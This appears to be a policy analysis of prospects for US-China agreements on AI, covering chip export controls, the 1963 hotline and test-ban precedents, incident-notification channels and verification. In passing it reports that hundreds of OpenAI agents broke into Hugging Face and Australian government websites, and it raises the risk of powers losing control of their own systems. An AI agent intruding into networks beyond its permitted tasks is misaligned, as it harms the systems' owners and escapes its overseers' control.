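The companies might benefit from rules that slow their competitors, so their motives deserve some suspicion. Their statements supporting restraint still weaken the claim that it must be imposed on a hostile industry. But each company wants its rivals, including those in China, to slow down too, and only governments can arrange that.

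### Chip controls as an alternative

A government that doubts it can reach an agreement can try to restrain its rival without one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the restrictions. According to AsiaOne, the new steps cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

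Such controls do not require other countries' agreement and can take effect immediately. They may also preserve a lead that would let American developers spend more time on safety without falling behind. But the rule does not require developers to use the lead that way, and Bessent says that the United States "must stay ahead".

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. Even so, American officials cannot use sales records to count the chips made in China. The rule on rentals has a similar drawback, because a Chinese developer that moves from rented chips abroad to a data centre at home stops leaving records with a foreign owner.

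China may also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, according to the Straits Times report on the chip dispute. The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

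The United States could use the controls to support an agreement by offering to relax them in return for inspections. It would then have to tie changes in the controls to verification, whereas so far it has tightened and loosened them in response to trade talks and domestic politics. The bargain may also become harder to strike, because Democrats in the new Congress want stricter controls.

### How rivals agreed in 1963

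In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Formal messages between their leaders were slow, and American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The memorandum specified a pair of teleprinters connected by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Berkowitz notes that people have compared the AI channel to this "red telephone", although the link carried written messages rather than speech. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other's translators an exact text. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that American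 aircraft were flying to help the USS *Liberty*, which Israel had attacked, so that Moscow would not think they were joining the war.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections of suspicious underground tremors. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore exempted underground tests and banned the rest, which both countries could detect with their own instruments. Public alarm helped, since scientists had found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

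| Condition | 1963 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fright | Near-war over Cuba | AI intrusions in several countries, but no known crisis between the two powers |
| A useful first step at low cost | Direct link, partial test ban | Incident channel, exchange of testing methods |
| Detection without inspectors | Yes, for tests above ground | Not reliably for training runs |
| Control of the technology | Governments ran the tests | Companies train most of the models |
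| The military balance | Each side could already destroy much of the other | Both sides expect AI to change it |
| Contact between leaders | One meeting, in 1961, then letters | Three meetings in 2026, with a fourth due |

As in the early 1960s, there are first steps available today that require little of either side, and Trump and Xi have met more often than Kennedy and Khrushchev did. But conditions are worse now for an agreement like the 1963 test ban, because a government that gives up a training run cannot be confident of detecting one by its rival.

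Governments also haven't had a shared fright over advanced AI. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but that was an attack by one American company's software on another company. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. Such an intrusion might alarm both governments enough to negotiate seriously.

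Governments should prepare a draft text before an AI disaster happens. They could adopt the two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on notification and assistance in the two years before the explosion. If diplomats began to define an AI incident only after a disaster, they would lose weeks during the period when agreement is easiest.

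### The obstacles and the best replies

Both governments fear losing the race. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won it, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". The best reply is that a mutual halt need not change who is ahead. If the United States led by eight months and stopped alone for a year, it would end up four months behind, but if both countries stopped, it would still lead by eight. That would make a halt less attractive to China. The lead could also shrink if Chinese developers used the halt to copy existing American methods. Confidence can help with smaller steps, such as talks. Chan thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve them.

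AI also changes faster than most treaties can be negotiated, but how long a negotiation takes depends heavily on its scope. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1963 hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis because it dealt with one narrow problem. A duty to warn of intrusions would also remain useful as AI changes, since it does not depend on how a model works or how much compute was used to train it.

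Inspection is harder to defend, because a visitor to a frontier data centre might learn a company's methods or see military work. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty got around their dispute over inspections by banning only the tests they could detect from outside. For AI, that approach would allow states to exchange incident notices and testing methods now. It would not allow a reliable cap on development, because the tools for protecting secrets during inspections are unfinished. Even a notice can reveal a flaw the recipient could exploit, so the first message could give only the time, the target, the effects and whether the agent has stopped. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survived would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

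Private developers complicate negotiations because governments have to make promises that companies will carry out. The Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same problem with thousands of factories, whereas only a few companies can train frontier models. Some would accept rules. OpenAI, for example, has said it would support mandatory incident reporting. The practical difficulty is domestic politics, particularly in the United States, where Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could promise that every developer would report.

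Mistrust affects all of these problems. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australian government websites. Allegations that China spied on Nvidia's former chief executive, which China calls groundless, have worsened relations. But governments make security agreements mainly with countries they distrust, and they can choose duties whose breach the other side might discover. For example, if China failed to report that a Chinese agent had entered an American network, the network's owner might find the evidence in its own logs.

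### The case against a strong agreement

Some critics would oppose a strict limit on AI even if every state would sign it, first because of the benefits people would lose. If a five-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, 500,000 people would die who could have been saved. With about 8 billion people alive, a halt that lowered the risk of human extinction by one in 16,000 would save the same number on average. Anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, and that a halt would make it less likely, therefore has reason to accept the delay.

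The critics' better argument is that a halt might not reduce the risk at all. It could push development into secret military projects with fewer safety checks, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show a difference in risk as small as one in 16,000. Verification is central to the case for a halt because the disagreement is mainly about whether a halt would work.

A strong agreement would also concentrate power. Someone would have to decide who may train a large model, and under most proposals the United States and China would have the final word. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a discouraging precedent because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons but required them to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all five still have them. States without frontier AI could reasonably demand a vote on the rules and a guaranteed share of the benefits before accepting a similar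 division.

Finally, governments could lock in a bad deal. The 1963 test ban ended most radioactive fallout, but it also calmed public opinion, and the United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more nuclear tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. An AI treaty that capped the wrong thing could similarly persuade voters that governments had solved the problem, while giving each major power a veto over improvements. This risk is a good reason to begin with modest duties and a fixed review date, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because the technology and the companies that depend on it will also become harder to control over time.

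### Prospects for four kinds of agreement

The United States and China are most likely to agree on incident notification. Both have already accepted the idea, neither would give up a lead by doing it, and either could be harmed if the other failed to report an incident. They seem more likely than not to have a staffed channel with a written definition of an incident by the end of 2027. They will probably set it up through a memorandum, since a treaty would need approval in Washington that nobody has started to seek. The main danger is that one side suspends the channel during a dispute over chips or Taiwan, as governments have done with military contacts.

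Shared testing standards are less likely, although the two sides may well compare methods. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks. American officials went further in the early 1960s, when they publicly described the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. A test of whether an AI agent stays within its permitted tasks would be similarly safe to share, but a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would not, because the questions themselves may be dangerous. Common tests for agents are possible within a few years, but a requirement to run them before release would probably take longer.

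Governments can easily declare narrow prohibitions, but compliance is hard to check. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The understanding about military AI could follow the same course. It would be more useful if the two governments wrote it down and named particular decisions that a human must make, starting with the use of nuclear weapons. They could plausibly do this at a summit. A binding ban on autonomous weapons is much less likely, since the United States opposes negotiating one and China abstained in the UN vote in October.

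Verified limits on development are very unlikely in the next few years. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so neither side has a reason to accept its current position. On current evidence, the chance of such a treaty being in force by 2030 is perhaps one in twenty.

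A severe accident could raise that figure quickly, as could evidence persuading the United States and China that the winner of the race would lose control of its own systems. They would still need a way to check each other's compliance, and neither inspectors nor sensors could provide one at short notice. The two governments could start now by testing inspection methods on a few data centres that do no secret work, without first agreeing to any limits.
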